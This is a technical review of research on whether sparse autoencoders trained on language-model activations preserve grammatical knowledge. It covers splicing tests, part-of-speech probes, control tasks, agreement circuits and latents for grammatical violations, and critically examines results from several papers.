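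| What was normalized | Dyck-2, L1 | Dyck-2, top-k | Expr, L1 | Expr, top-k | English, L1 | English, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 49.3 | 33.3 | 99.9 | 0.3 | 92.5 |
| Inputs and decoder directions, with b_pre | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 69.1 | 1.1 | 50.1 |
| Inputs | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 80.8 |
| Inputs and reconstructions | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Top-k SAEs usually did better than those with an L1 penalty, but Menon and colleagues found no other clear trend. For Expr, changing the normalization reduced the top-k score from 99.9% to zero. Neither "SAEs preserve grammar" nor "SAEs destroy grammar" is therefore true for every setting in this one experiment.

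Each figure is an average over SAEs of different sizes and sparsity levels, so 49% for Dyck-2 might mean that half the SAEs worked perfectly and the others failed. One wrong token also makes a whole string invalid, so if strings were 50 tokens long, an error rate of 1.4% per token would leave only 49% of them valid. Dyck-2 may also be harder to preserve because the model must track the type of every open bracket, whereas Expr requires only a count.

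The test is lenient in other respects. A single digit is a valid Expr string, so a spliced model that could no longer count and always stopped after one digit would score 100%. Some of the top-k SAEs were also barely sparse, with 128 active latents for an activation of 128 entries. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of entries. These SAEs may partly explain the high averages for top-k.

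Menon and colleagues also found latents that closely matched grammatical properties. In Expr, one was active almost exactly when the string needed one more expression (a correlation of 0.97). In the English-like language, others matched adjectives, verbs, adverbs and conjunctions, with correlations from 0.93 to above 0.99. To test whether the model used these latents, the researchers fixed them at chosen values during splicing.

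They gave the Expr model unfinished strings that needed one, two, four or eight more expressions, and set the counting latent to its maximum, to zero or to minus the maximum. The model produced the required number of expressions every time. In the English-like language, only nouns can follow an adjective, so raising the adjective latent should have produced more nouns. At 11 settings of this latent, neither the mix of parts of speech nor the share of grammatical strings visibly changed. Latents for other parts of speech had no effect either.

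Since the spliced Expr model still counted correctly, its second layer must have obtained the count another way. Other latents may carry it, or the second layer may recompute it from the operators and digits. A spliced model can therefore handle grammar well without using the latent that seems to represent it.

Menon and colleagues then added a term to the SAE's training loss to encourage latents that affect the output. The term penalizes the SAE if mixing the latents of two tokens does not mix the model's outputs in the same proportions. With it, they found adjective, verb and adverb latents that changed the output as predicted, although the share of grammatical strings fell sharply when the mix of parts of speech changed a lot. For Dyck-2 and Expr, they found no interpretable latents. They attribute this to the new term's bias towards features that the feedforward block uses, whereas matching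 brackets and counting depend on attention. Agreement in "The keys to the cabinet are old" also depends on attention, so the method might miss it too.

The English-like language is too simple to show whether an SAE preserves agreement, and its vocabulary has only 60 words. The experiment is better evidence that training settings can determine whether grammar survives splicing, and that the only way to find out is to test each SAE.

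### Are reconstruction errors worse than random ones?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed a model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. If SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size, the model's behaviour can change substantially even when the reconstruction error is small. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replied that the random points were a poor comparison.

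Both sides measured the change in predictions with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For next-token probabilities P from the original model and Q from the altered one, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln(P(t) / Q(t))

where the sum runs over all tokens t in the vocabulary. It is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability.

A random point at a fixed distance is equally likely to lie in any direction. Real activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, so most of a random error may fall where the model is not sensitive. Lee and Heimersheim therefore drew two random vectors r₁ and r₂ from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between them as the direction of the error:

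x′ = x + ‖x − x̂‖ · (r₁ − r₂) / ‖r₁ − r₂‖

They also tried the difference between two real activations. An earlier baseline had moved x towards a random activation, which partly subtracts x. They found that this subtraction had a large effect of its own, which made the comparison unfair.

Lee and Heimersheim confirmed on about two million tokens of web text that SAE errors in GPT-2 small change predictions much more than errors in uniformly random directions. The gap was generally much smaller against the new baselines. It almost disappeared at layer 6, but results varied considerably at other layers. They conclude that SAE errors are not pathologically harmful, though they could not explain the differences between layers.

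Their reply is convincing on the average size of the effect, but it doesn't show that SAE errors are harmless to grammar. An SAE error and a random error can produce the same average KL divergence while affecting different predictions. SAE errors are also partly systematic, and Engels and colleagues could predict their size especially well from the activation (over 90%). A systematic error could remove the information about whether the subject is singular or plural from every sentence, whereas a random error would strengthen it in some sentences and weaken it in others.

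Lee and Heimersheim's baseline would be a useful control for BLiMP. An experimenter could run the model on both x̂ and x′. If the model scored higher on BLiMP with x′, the SAE would be damaging grammar more than a typical error of the same size does.

They also tested end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's output probabilities instead of the activation itself. These SAEs' errors changed predictions little up to a certain length and much more beyond it, while the effect of ordinary SAE errors stayed close to the matched baseline. Reconstruction error is therefore a particularly poor guide to how an end-to-end SAE affects grammar.

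### When splicing lowers the loss

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an SAE that improves the model's predictions when spliced in, although splicing normally makes them worse. The method chooses a layer for each token. It estimates how much the log-probability of the next token would fall if each layer's activation were deleted, by multiplying that activation by the gradient of the log-probability. It then puts the layers' scores on a common scale and replaces the activation only at the layer with the highest score.

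Zeng and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, choosing a layer from 3 to 11 for each token. The table shows their results with 64 active latents. RouteSAE, an earlier method, also chooses a layer for each token, but with a learned router.

| SAE | Change in loss (nats) | KL divergence from original model |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 |
| ScopeSAE, decoder retrained to match the original model's predictions | +0.07 | 98 |
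| Top-k | +0.10 | 109 |
| RouteSAE | +0.11 | 83 |

ScopeSAE's loss recovered is 103%, but its KL divergence is more than four times that of the top-k SAE. These KL figures are very unlikely to be in nats per token, since the losses are about 4 nats. If they are totals over the 512-token texts, they come to about 1.0 nats per token for ScopeSAE and 0.2 for the top-k SAE.

Zeng and colleagues argue that ScopeSAE sharpens the prediction by removing parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the next token. As evidence, they split the reconstruction error into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the perpendicular part back to the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.33 nats. They attribute the high KL divergence to better predictions rather than to a bad reconstruction.

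That may be right, but a model whose predictions have improved has not been preserved. Retraining the decoder to match the original model's predictions reduced the KL divergence to 98 and eliminated the improvement in loss. The same conflict could arise with grammar. Suppose the original model sometimes writes "The keys to the cabinet is", a mistake people make too, and the spliced model writes "are". BLiMP accuracy would rise, but the spliced model would be no use to a researcher trying to explain the mistake, because it no longer makes it.

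When measuring loss, ScopeSAE's main experiments choose which layer to alter using the actual next token, which the model is supposed to predict. In a BLiMP pair, the method could therefore alter one layer at "cabinet" when scoring "are" and another when scoring "is". The two probabilities would come from differently altered models, and such probabilities need not add up to 1 over the whole vocabulary. Zeng and colleagues partly address this by repeating the test with the layer chosen using the model's own most likely next token. The loss still fell by about 0.21 nats, so access to the right answer does not explain the improvement. A BLiMP test should use this version.

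Grammatical information could also bypass ScopeSAE's reconstructions. If the method replaces the activations at "keys" in layer 11 and at "cabinet" in layer 4, an attention head in layer 6 can copy the subject's number from "keys" to "cabinet" without using either reconstruction. The choice of model may also matter. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct was further trained to follow instructions, so its predictions on ordinary web text may have more room for improvement than those of a model trained only to predict text.

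An experimenter has to compare the two runs pair by pair to tell whether an SAE preserves a model's grammatical behaviour or only its overall accuracy. Suppose a model gets 820 of 1,000 pairs right before splicing and 820 after, but 60 pairs that were right are now wrong and 60 that were wrong are now right. The retained share is 100%, yet the model has changed its choice on 12% of the pairs.

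## Do the latents hold grammar, or mostly the identity of words?

A probe can detect plural nouns from latents that each respond to one word, such as "keys", even if the SAE has no general latent for number. Those latents don't help at "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet", where predicting the verb requires the number of a noun three words earlier. A probe that succeeds on latents may therefore be detecting grammar that the model computed from context, or only the identity of words. A recent study of word categories allows a rough comparison of the two explanations.

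### Word categories in LLaMA 3 8B

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used the GUM treebank, a collection of English texts that includes news, academic articles and social media posts. It has 14,353 sentences, and each of its 252,284 words and punctuation marks has one of 17 part-of-speech tags. They ran LLaMA 3 8B on the text, took the activations at layer 30, close to the output, and encoded them with a publicly released SAE that has 131,072 latents. When the model split a word into several tokens, they used the first.

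They trained logistic regression probes on the latents, on the original activations and on the input embeddings:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents at layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Original activations at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Input embeddings | 0.88 | 0.78 |

In the macro F1, the catch-all tag X, with 331 examples in the training data, counts as much as the noun tag, with 29,289.

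The score on the embeddings matters most here because it shows how well a probe can tag words without context. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so the probe must give "record" the same tag both times in "The clerks record every record twice". It still gets 88% of the tags right, because most words belong to one category most of the time. By layer 30 the original activations also contain information from the preceding words, and a probe on them beats the one on embeddings by four points of accuracy and six of macro F1. The SAE computes its latents from those activations, yet a probe on the latents does no better than the one on embeddings.

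The retained share therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Always answering "noun" would give an accuracy of about 0.17, and against that baseline the latents retain about 95% of the original probe's advantage. Against the embedding baseline they retain (0.88 − 0.88) / (0.92 − 0.88), or 0%, though the published scores are rounded and the true share could be as high as 25%. The embedding baseline is better for measuring grammar because it subtracts what a probe can learn from the word alone.

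The latents may still hold information from context even if a probe on them scores the same as a probe on embeddings. The probe on latents might get more of the ambiguous words right but make more mistakes on rare ones. Scoring only the words that occur with more than one tag would separate these effects.

It is also unclear whether the score in the table comes from a probe on all the latents or on a subset of 498 that Bondielli and colleagues selected. They write that the SAE probe uses about eight times fewer features than the probes on activations and embeddings, which fits the subset, since an activation has 4,096 entries. But elsewhere they report slightly lower scores for the subset (0.87 and 0.76). If the score in the table does come from the subset, a probe on all the latents might do better.

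Bondielli and colleagues read the results more favourably. They call the three probes comparable and say they don't claim that SAEs are better for probing. They see the SAE's contribution as localisation, because it lets them identify the latents that carry each category, which is harder to do with ordinary activations. That is a reasonable claim about interpretability, and it can be true even if the SAE loses contextual information.

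The choice of layer doesn't seem to explain the result. With latents selected separately at layers 2, 15 and 30, accuracy was 0.87, 0.88 and 0.87. The model has had little chance to use context by layer 2, so these figures also suggest that most of the score comes from the words themselves. But the study has no matching scores for the original activations at layers 2 and 15, so the loss from the SAE might be larger or smaller there than at layer 30.

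### Random labels as a control

Researchers often check whether a probe has merely memorised words by giving it a control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and applies it everywhere the word occurs in the corpus, so "record" might always be tagged as a preposition. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses this method. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) draws the random tags in proportion to how often each tag really occurs.

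The random labels have no connection to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They found that linear probes were more selective on part-of-speech tagging than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

In the part-of-speech study, the real probe had an accuracy of 0.88 and the control probe 0.54, so the real probe's selectivity is 34 points. The control probe's macro F1 was 0.42. Bondielli and colleagues give the real probe's macro F1 as 0.97 in their text but 0.78 in their table. The 0.97 is almost certainly a mistake, because they describe the gap between the probes as 34 to 37 points. A macro F1 of 0.78 would make the gap 36 points, or 37 if rounding accounts for the difference, whereas 0.97 would make it 55.

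They conclude from the control that "lexical identity plays a minor role". Their own embedding probe is strong evidence against this, because it uses only token identity and does as well as the probe on latents.

The two results are compatible because real tags are much easier to learn from word identity than random ones. Nouns tend to have similar embeddings, so a linear probe can separate many nouns from many verbs with one boundary, which also works for words the probe never saw in training. Random labels are scattered across the vocabulary, so the probe has to learn them word by word. The control therefore shows that the probe did more than memorise an arbitrary list, but not that it used context. Running the control on the embeddings would test this explanation. If it is right, the embedding probe should also do far better on real tags than on random ones.

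Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, criticize control tasks for removing ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it has one label throughout. The best possible model for the task is a pure memoriser that guesses the most common tag for words it hasn't seen. If u is the share of test tokens whose words are new and m is the error rate of always guessing the most common tag, its accuracy is

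1 − u · m

With u = 10% and m = 80% (invented figures), that is 92%. The actual control probe scored only 54%, either because it memorised badly or because the latents don't identify rarer words clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related doubt about whether success on a control task comes from the probe alone. In its experiments, a prompting-based probe had the lowest selectivity, the opposite of what the paper's other tests showed.

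### What the selected latents respond to

To find the 498 latents, Bondielli and colleagues ranked the latents for each tag by their weight in that tag's probe. Starting from the top, they kept just enough latents that 95% of the tag's tokens activated at least one of them. The 498 latents are all those kept for any tag, and 12% of them were kept for more than one.

A classifier trained on these latents had an accuracy of 0.87. When the researchers replaced half of them with random latents, accuracy fell to 0.69, and with only random latents it was 0.24. This shows that the selected latents carry information about word category, but random latents are a weak baseline. Most latents in a sparse code are active on few tokens, so a random set often gives the classifier no information. Random latents that are active as often as the selected ones would be a stricter baseline.

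The lists vary greatly in length. The published percentages imply about four latents for coordinating conjunctions such as "and", and about 80 for adjectives. Bondielli and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the SAE represents some categories more abstractly than others. A category with a few fixed words needs only a few latents, each of which could respond to one word.

They also tested the lists on simple sentences such as "I see the dog" and "I walk", built from 160 nouns and 20 verbs. Here they counted a category as predicted if any latent on its list was active. Recall was 0.94, but precision was only 0.19. Dividing recall by precision shows that each token activated the lists of about five categories on average, usually including the correct one.

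This rule is very lenient because a single active latent satisfies it, and the researchers chose the lists for coverage rather than exclusivity. Low precision is therefore partly caused by the method. Some latents also respond to the first token of a sentence, regardless of that token's category. When the researchers put "1." in front of the sentences, the activity they had seen on "I" moved to the number.

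The overlaps in the treebank itself are more informative. Latents on the verb list are also active on nouns that share a form with a verb, as in "to drink" and "the drink". Latents on the subordinating conjunction list are also active on prepositions, and words such as "after" and "since" can be either. One would expect this if the latents respond partly to the word and not only to its role in the sentence.

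### Why training favours words

An SAE's training loss favors learning common words first. The loss is an average over tokens, so a latent lowers it more if it reduces the error on many of them. If "the" makes up 5% of the training text and a certain kind of question affects 0.1% of tokens, a latent for "the" lowers the loss 50 times as much as a latent for the question that removes the same amount of error per token.

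Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found evidence that many latents in publicly released SAEs for GPT-2 small mostly hold the identity of words. They estimate that 35–45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. The SAEs also reconstructed frequent tokens more accurately than rare ones, with fewer active latents.

The imbalance in the training text is only part of their explanation. They also found that a token's activation depends largely on that token and the few before it. In GPT-2 small, activations computed from only the last three tokens were generally close to those computed from the whole text. An SAE can therefore achieve a low squared error by learning common short phrases. The small error that remains may contain what the model has carried over from further back, such as whether a distant subject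 is singular or plural.

Some latents depend on wider context. Dooms and Wilhelm found a minority of latents at layer 8 that did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that probably depends on wider context too, because it is active on "He will can go", where every word is common and only the combination is wrong.

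To free latents for context, Dooms and Wilhelm add a table with one learned vector T(t) for each token t in the vocabulary:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre + T(t)

The encoder is unchanged, but the table supplies what is typical of the token, so the latents need to add only what the context changes. For "record", the table could supply a mixture of the noun and the verb, and the latents could move the reconstruction towards one or the other.

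In GPT-2 small, these SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents. In Pythia 1.4B, splicing in an ordinary top-k SAE at layer 12 raised the model's loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for the version with a table. Dooms and Wilhelm trained the Pythia SAEs only briefly and did not test agreement or acceptability. We don't yet know whether the freed latents help preserve grammar.

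With the table added, the best linear probe on z is no longer guaranteed to match the best one on x̂, because x̂ also contains T(t). A probe on the latents could do badly at word categories simply because the table now stores that information.

### Two meanings of "syntactic"

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, also argue that ordinary SAEs favour local patterns, but they call these patterns syntactic. They object that SAEs learn features such as "The" at the start of a sentence, at the expense of meaning. A reader could easily take this as evidence that SAEs preserve syntax well.

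Their remedy uses the fact that a text's topic changes slowly, while properties such as "plural noun" change from one token to the next. They set aside 20% of the latents as "high-level" and add a term to the training loss that encourages these latents to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens and different activations across texts. The other 80% reconstruct what is left.

They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M with exam questions, using probes to identify the question's subject area (meaning), which question a token came from (context) and the token's part of speech (syntax). The new SAEs did much better than ordinary ones on meaning and context, with little or no loss on syntax. But the balance depended on the settings. When they compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy in Pythia rose by 11 points on context and fell by 10 on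 syntax.

The syntax labels came from spaCy, a program that tags parts of speech automatically. The embedding probe in the LLaMA study shows that a probe can predict most such tags from the word alone. Much of what Bhalla and colleagues call syntactic information may therefore be what Dooms and Wilhelm call token reconstruction. Despite the different terms, the two papers largely agree about what SAEs learn.

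Bhalla and colleagues also assume that syntax is mostly local. That fits word endings and punctuation, but not long-distance dependencies. The grammatical number of a distant subject stays the same over several tokens, so it behaves more like their high-level features than their syntactic ones. An SAE could do well on their syntax test and still lose the subject's number.

### Sentences with a known structure

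In ordinary text, researchers don't know which features an SAE ought to find. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, avoid this problem by using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". They combine five verbs with 77 occupations that can be subject or object, which gives 159 concepts that pair a word with a position, such as "actor as subject".

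They trained top-k SAEs on one vector per sentence. For three language models, this was the last layer's activation at the full stop. The other three were embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They also trained supervised SAEs, whose loss ties each latent to one of the 159 concepts. R² is the share of the variation between sentences that the SAE reconstructs. Quality is the chance that a latent is more active on a sentence with its concept than on one without it, averaged over latents, with ties counted as half.

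| Model | Top-k R² | Top-k quality | Supervised R² | Supervised quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 0.98 | 72.5% | 0.97 | 99.99% |
| EmbeddingGemma (embedding) | 0.99 | 92.6% | 0.99 | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding 8B (embedding) | 0.98 | 80.8% | 0.96 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.97 | 94.1% | 1.00 | 99.8% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.98 | 94.0% | 0.99 | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.99 | 97.9% | 0.99 | 99.5% |

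The top-k SAEs reconstruct the vectors well, but their latents match the concepts less closely than the supervised ones do. Zhang and McCoy expected this, because a top-k SAE's training does not specify which concepts to learn. They assigned each latent the concept it matched best on the training sentences and then scored it on new ones. A latent that is never active scores 50%, so unused latents could account for part of the shortfall. Word frequency is an unlikely cause, since every occupation appears about equally often.

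A high quality score also doesn't show that a latent represents a word's position. Suppose a latent is equally active whenever "actor" appears, as subject or object. It is then active on every sentence with the concept "actor as subject". Of the sentences without that concept, only 1 in 77 has "actor" as the object and produces a tie, which counts as half. The latent's quality is therefore (76 + ½)/77, or 99.4%, even though its activity doesn't distinguish subject from object.

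An SAE made only of such latents would give the same reconstruction for "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". Probes on the original vectors identified the subject and the object with at least 96% accuracy in the three models for which Zhang and McCoy give exact figures, so the vectors do contain this information. Training the same probes on the reconstructions would show whether the SAEs preserve it.

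*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) gives a geometric reason why some SAEs have trouble with word categories. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a category only if such a boundary separates it from all the others. A top-k SAE has more flexible boundaries, but it uses the same number of latents, k, for every token, even though some categories vary along more dimensions than others. On artificial clusters of points, top-k SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster occupied.

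They then trained small transformers on the English-like artificial language from Menon and colleagues' splicing experiment and looked for latents that matched its parts of speech. Their own design, SpaDE, activates latents according to how close an activation is to learned reference points. Its best latents matched the parts of speech perfectly, with an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU latents had lower F1 scores, which peaked at a different level of sparsity for each part of speech. Top-k SAEs needed a different k to reconstruct each one well.

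A low F1 for single latents doesn't mean that the SAE has lost the category, since several latents may share it. The perfect scores are also limited evidence, because each of the language's 60 words belongs to only one part of speech. They show that a latent can group words such as the ten nouns, but not that it can distinguish the noun "record" from the verb.

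## Does the model use the grammatical features that an SAE isolates?

A latent can match a word category or a subject's number perfectly and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test whether the model uses the latent, a researcher changes it and checks whether the model's grammatical choice changes as predicted and everything else stays the same. If a latent represents a plural subject, lowering it in "The keys to the cabinet" should make "is" more likely than "are" without changing the verb's tense or making a noun more likely.

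The researcher can set the latent to zero (ablation), raise it well above its usual value (steering), or copy in its value from a paired sentence (patching). Patching is the easiest to interpret because it gives the latent a value that occurs naturally. Many of these experiments leave the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation, so they can show that the model uses a latent, but not whether the SAE has lost other information the model needs.

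### Treating the reconstruction error as part of the model

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found a way to study both. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, with separate SAEs for each layer's attention output, feedforward output and residual stream. They then wrote every activation as

x = x̂ + ε, where ε = x − x̂

Splitting each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and an error ε doesn't change the model's output, because the two parts add up to the original activation. Researchers can then treat each latent as a separate node in the computation, and each error vector as a single node. The errors made up between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations.

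To find the nodes that matter for agreement, Marks and colleagues used pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let m be log P(are) − log P(is). The effect of a node is

effect = m(first sentence, node set to its value in the second) − m(first sentence)

The two sentences in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. A node therefore has a large effect only if its value depends on the subject's number and later computation responds to that value. Testing each node separately would take too many runs, so the effects were estimated from gradients at ten points between the node's values on the two sentences. The nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold form the circuit.

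They found circuits for four kinds of agreement: simple ("The parents are"), inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"), across a relative clause, and across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars have"). To test a circuit, they replaced every node outside it with that node's average over the dataset and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

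where the empty circuit has averages everywhere. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison is unfair to neurons, since one error node can hold a whole vector of information. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the error nodes.

Removing the residual-stream SAEs' errors severely damaged performance on agreement and limited how well even the largest circuits could do. Removing the attention and feedforward SAEs' errors did less harm.

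When a circuit includes every latent but no error terms, the model runs on the SAEs' reconstructions plus an average error. That average is the same for every sentence, so it cannot show whether the subject is singular or plural. The experiment is in effect a splicing test on subject-verb agreement, and the resulting drop indicates what the SAEs have lost. Marks and colleagues plot this drop but do not give a number for it.

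This test is demanding because it splices in SAEs at several layers at once, so their errors can build up. The attention and feedforward SAEs did less harm, but this doesn't show that they were better, since information can bypass them through the residual stream. The latents may also have encoded the subject's number despite the damage. The L1 penalty in these SAEs shrinks latent activations, which can leave part of the number signal in the reconstruction error even if a latent still identifies every plural subject.

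Marks and colleagues also removed the circuit's latents and kept the rest of the model, including all the errors. Removing only a few latents eliminated the model's performance on agreement. The errors therefore could not support agreement alone, and full performance required both the latents and the errors.

They noticed that circuits from better SAEs attributed a smaller share of the total effect to error nodes, and suggested using this share to measure an SAE's quality. For subject-verb agreement, the share would estimate how much of the signal the model uses to choose the verb's form lies outside the latents.

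For agreement across a relative clause, they also examined a circuit of 86 nodes by hand. Some latents detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase and help carry the subject's number to the end of it. This is a plausible account of how the model handles agreement, but the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, so the circuit explains about a fifth of the behaviour.

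### Following a subject's number to the verb

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied the same model with many of the same sentences. They trained new SAEs on the embeddings and on the attention and feedforward outputs. They used 367 pairs of verb forms instead of one, because a latent that affects the choice between "has" and "have" might have to do with tense rather than number. Their score B combines the log ratios of singular to plural forms, giving more weight to verbs that the model is likely to produce. It also penalizes changes that alter which verbs are likely.

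They then copied a latent's value from the singular sentence into the plural one and calculated how much of the difference in B this reversed:

strength = (B(plural, latent from singular) − B(plural)) / (B(singular) − B(plural))

A strength of 1 means that changing one latent gives the plural sentence the verb preference of the singular one. The table shows the strongest embedding latent in each of three models, first for changing plural to singular, then for singular to plural.

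| Model | Across a prepositional phrase | Across a relative clause | Inside a relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

These are large effects for single latents. But an embedding doesn't depend on context, so the latents in the table encode only the noun's own grammatical number. The syntactic step is carrying that information to the verb. In Pythia, Solinsky and Pakhomov traced this step to latents at the last token before the verb. When they changed one plural-noun latent at the subject, a plural-verb latent at the end of the clause moved about 75% of the way to its value in the singular sentence.

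Their best evidence that the model uses these features comes from errors in subject-verb agreement. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular to agree with "mother", but a nearby plural word often makes language models more likely to predict a plural verb. When the main subject is plural, Pythia copies a plural latent onto every word of the relative clause. Removing that latent from the last token made a singular verb more likely and eliminated much of the interference from the plural subject. This suggests that the model uses the latent, since removing one that merely accompanied plural subjects would not be expected to have this effect.

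Another latent shows why changing the output is not enough to establish that the model uses a feature. Raising this latent at the end of sentences like "The man that the dog sees" strongly promoted plural verbs. But without the edit, its value there depended on the number of "dog", not "man", so the model could not have been using it to choose the verb for "man". This is a real case of the problem in Lamsiyah and colleagues' three-number example, where an edit changes the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Solinsky and Pakhomov now also require that a latent's unedited values differ clearly between singular and plural sentences.

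In Pythia and Gemma, removing a plural latent changed the verb more than adding one did, and nearly all the number latents the researchers found were active on plurals. They conclude that these models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. The difference between removing and adding might also come partly from how the SAE splits the plural across latents. In Pythia, eight embedding latents affected agreement across a relative clause, with strengths from 0.20 to 0.64. These strengths add up to 3.6, so the effects must overlap heavily. If the model needs several of these latents together, removing one disrupts the plural, but adding one to a singular noun doesn't create it. In Llama, where one latent dominates, adding it had a larger effect than removing it in all three constructions.

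### Are there latents for grammatical errors?

A model might also have latents that detect a violation and make the sentence less probable. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* looks for them in GPT-2 small, three Gemma 3 models and two Qwen3.5 models, using BLiMP's minimal pairs. Its sensitivity score for latent j is the average, over all pairs and tokens, of

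zⱼ(ungrammatical sentence) − zⱼ(grammatical sentence)

The researchers set the highest-scoring latents to zero (15 of them in GPT-2) and compared the result with removing equally many random ones. They counted a grammatical phenomenon as confirmed only if the removal passed three tests at the same layer:

- Effect: ungrammatical sentences become more probable, and more so than after removing random latents.
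- Stability: the log-probability of grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05 on average, and not significantly differently from the change with random latents.
- Contrast: the difference between ungrammatical and grammatical sentences is positive, and larger than with random latents.

The table gives the number of phenomena, out of 13, that meet each condition in at least one layer, before requiring statistical significance.

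| Model | Effect | Stability | Contrast | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 13 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

Only one of the 78 combinations of model and phenomenon passes every test with statistical significance. It is in GPT-2, but the paper doesn't name the phenomenon, and none passes in the detailed GPT-2 results, which use one layer per phenomenon. No latents were shared across all the phenomena. The researchers conclude that the latents they found mostly affect how probable a sentence is in general. In GPT-2, removing the latents for subject-verb agreement raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical ones by 0.23. The latents for filler-gap dependencies, such as the one in "What did Betsy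 paint a picture of?", were more specific. Removing them raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.59 and of grammatical ones by 0.20.

Some of the failures come from the tests themselves. On irregular word forms, removing the chosen latents changed the log-probability of grammatical sentences by 0.016, compared with 0.029 for random latents. This counts as a stability failure because the difference was statistically significant, even though removing the chosen latents affected the grammatical sentences less.

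The contrast test is harder to defend. Its formula compares the log-probabilities of the two sentences after the removal, not how much each one changed, so a phenomenon passes only if the altered model prefers the ungrammatical sentences on average. Subject-verb agreement fails for this reason, although its ungrammatical sentences gained slightly more log-probability than its grammatical ones. Subtracting the published changes gives the preferences before the removal. In the detailed GPT-2 results, the average already favoured the ungrammatical sentences for seven of the eight phenomena that pass. The removal reversed the average preference only for filler-gap dependencies.

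Those starting preferences come from GPT-2 with the SAE spliced in. They are surprising for a model with a reported accuracy of 80%. Damage from splicing could explain them, but so could a few pairs with very large differences, or pairs of unequal length. Computing the same averages for the original model would help show whether splicing is the cause.

Latents can encode grammar even if none of them detects violations. For example, a model can prefer "are" because a latent represents a plural subject, without any latent activating on an ungrammatical "is".

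### Steering grammar in generated text

The agreement experiments measure the probability of the next word. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) instead changed grammatical properties of whole translations. They first trained SAEs on layer 16 of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, and probes for properties such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. They then used gradients to pick the 32 latents that most influenced each probe. For a given property, the overlap between different languages' latents reached 50%, and one latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

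Removing every latent shared by at least two languages reduced the probes' average performance in Llama 3 to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents reduced it to 64%. The probes therefore depend on shared latents, but this does not show that the model does, because the probes are not part of it. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some latents with a strong effect on a probe had much less effect on the text the model generated.

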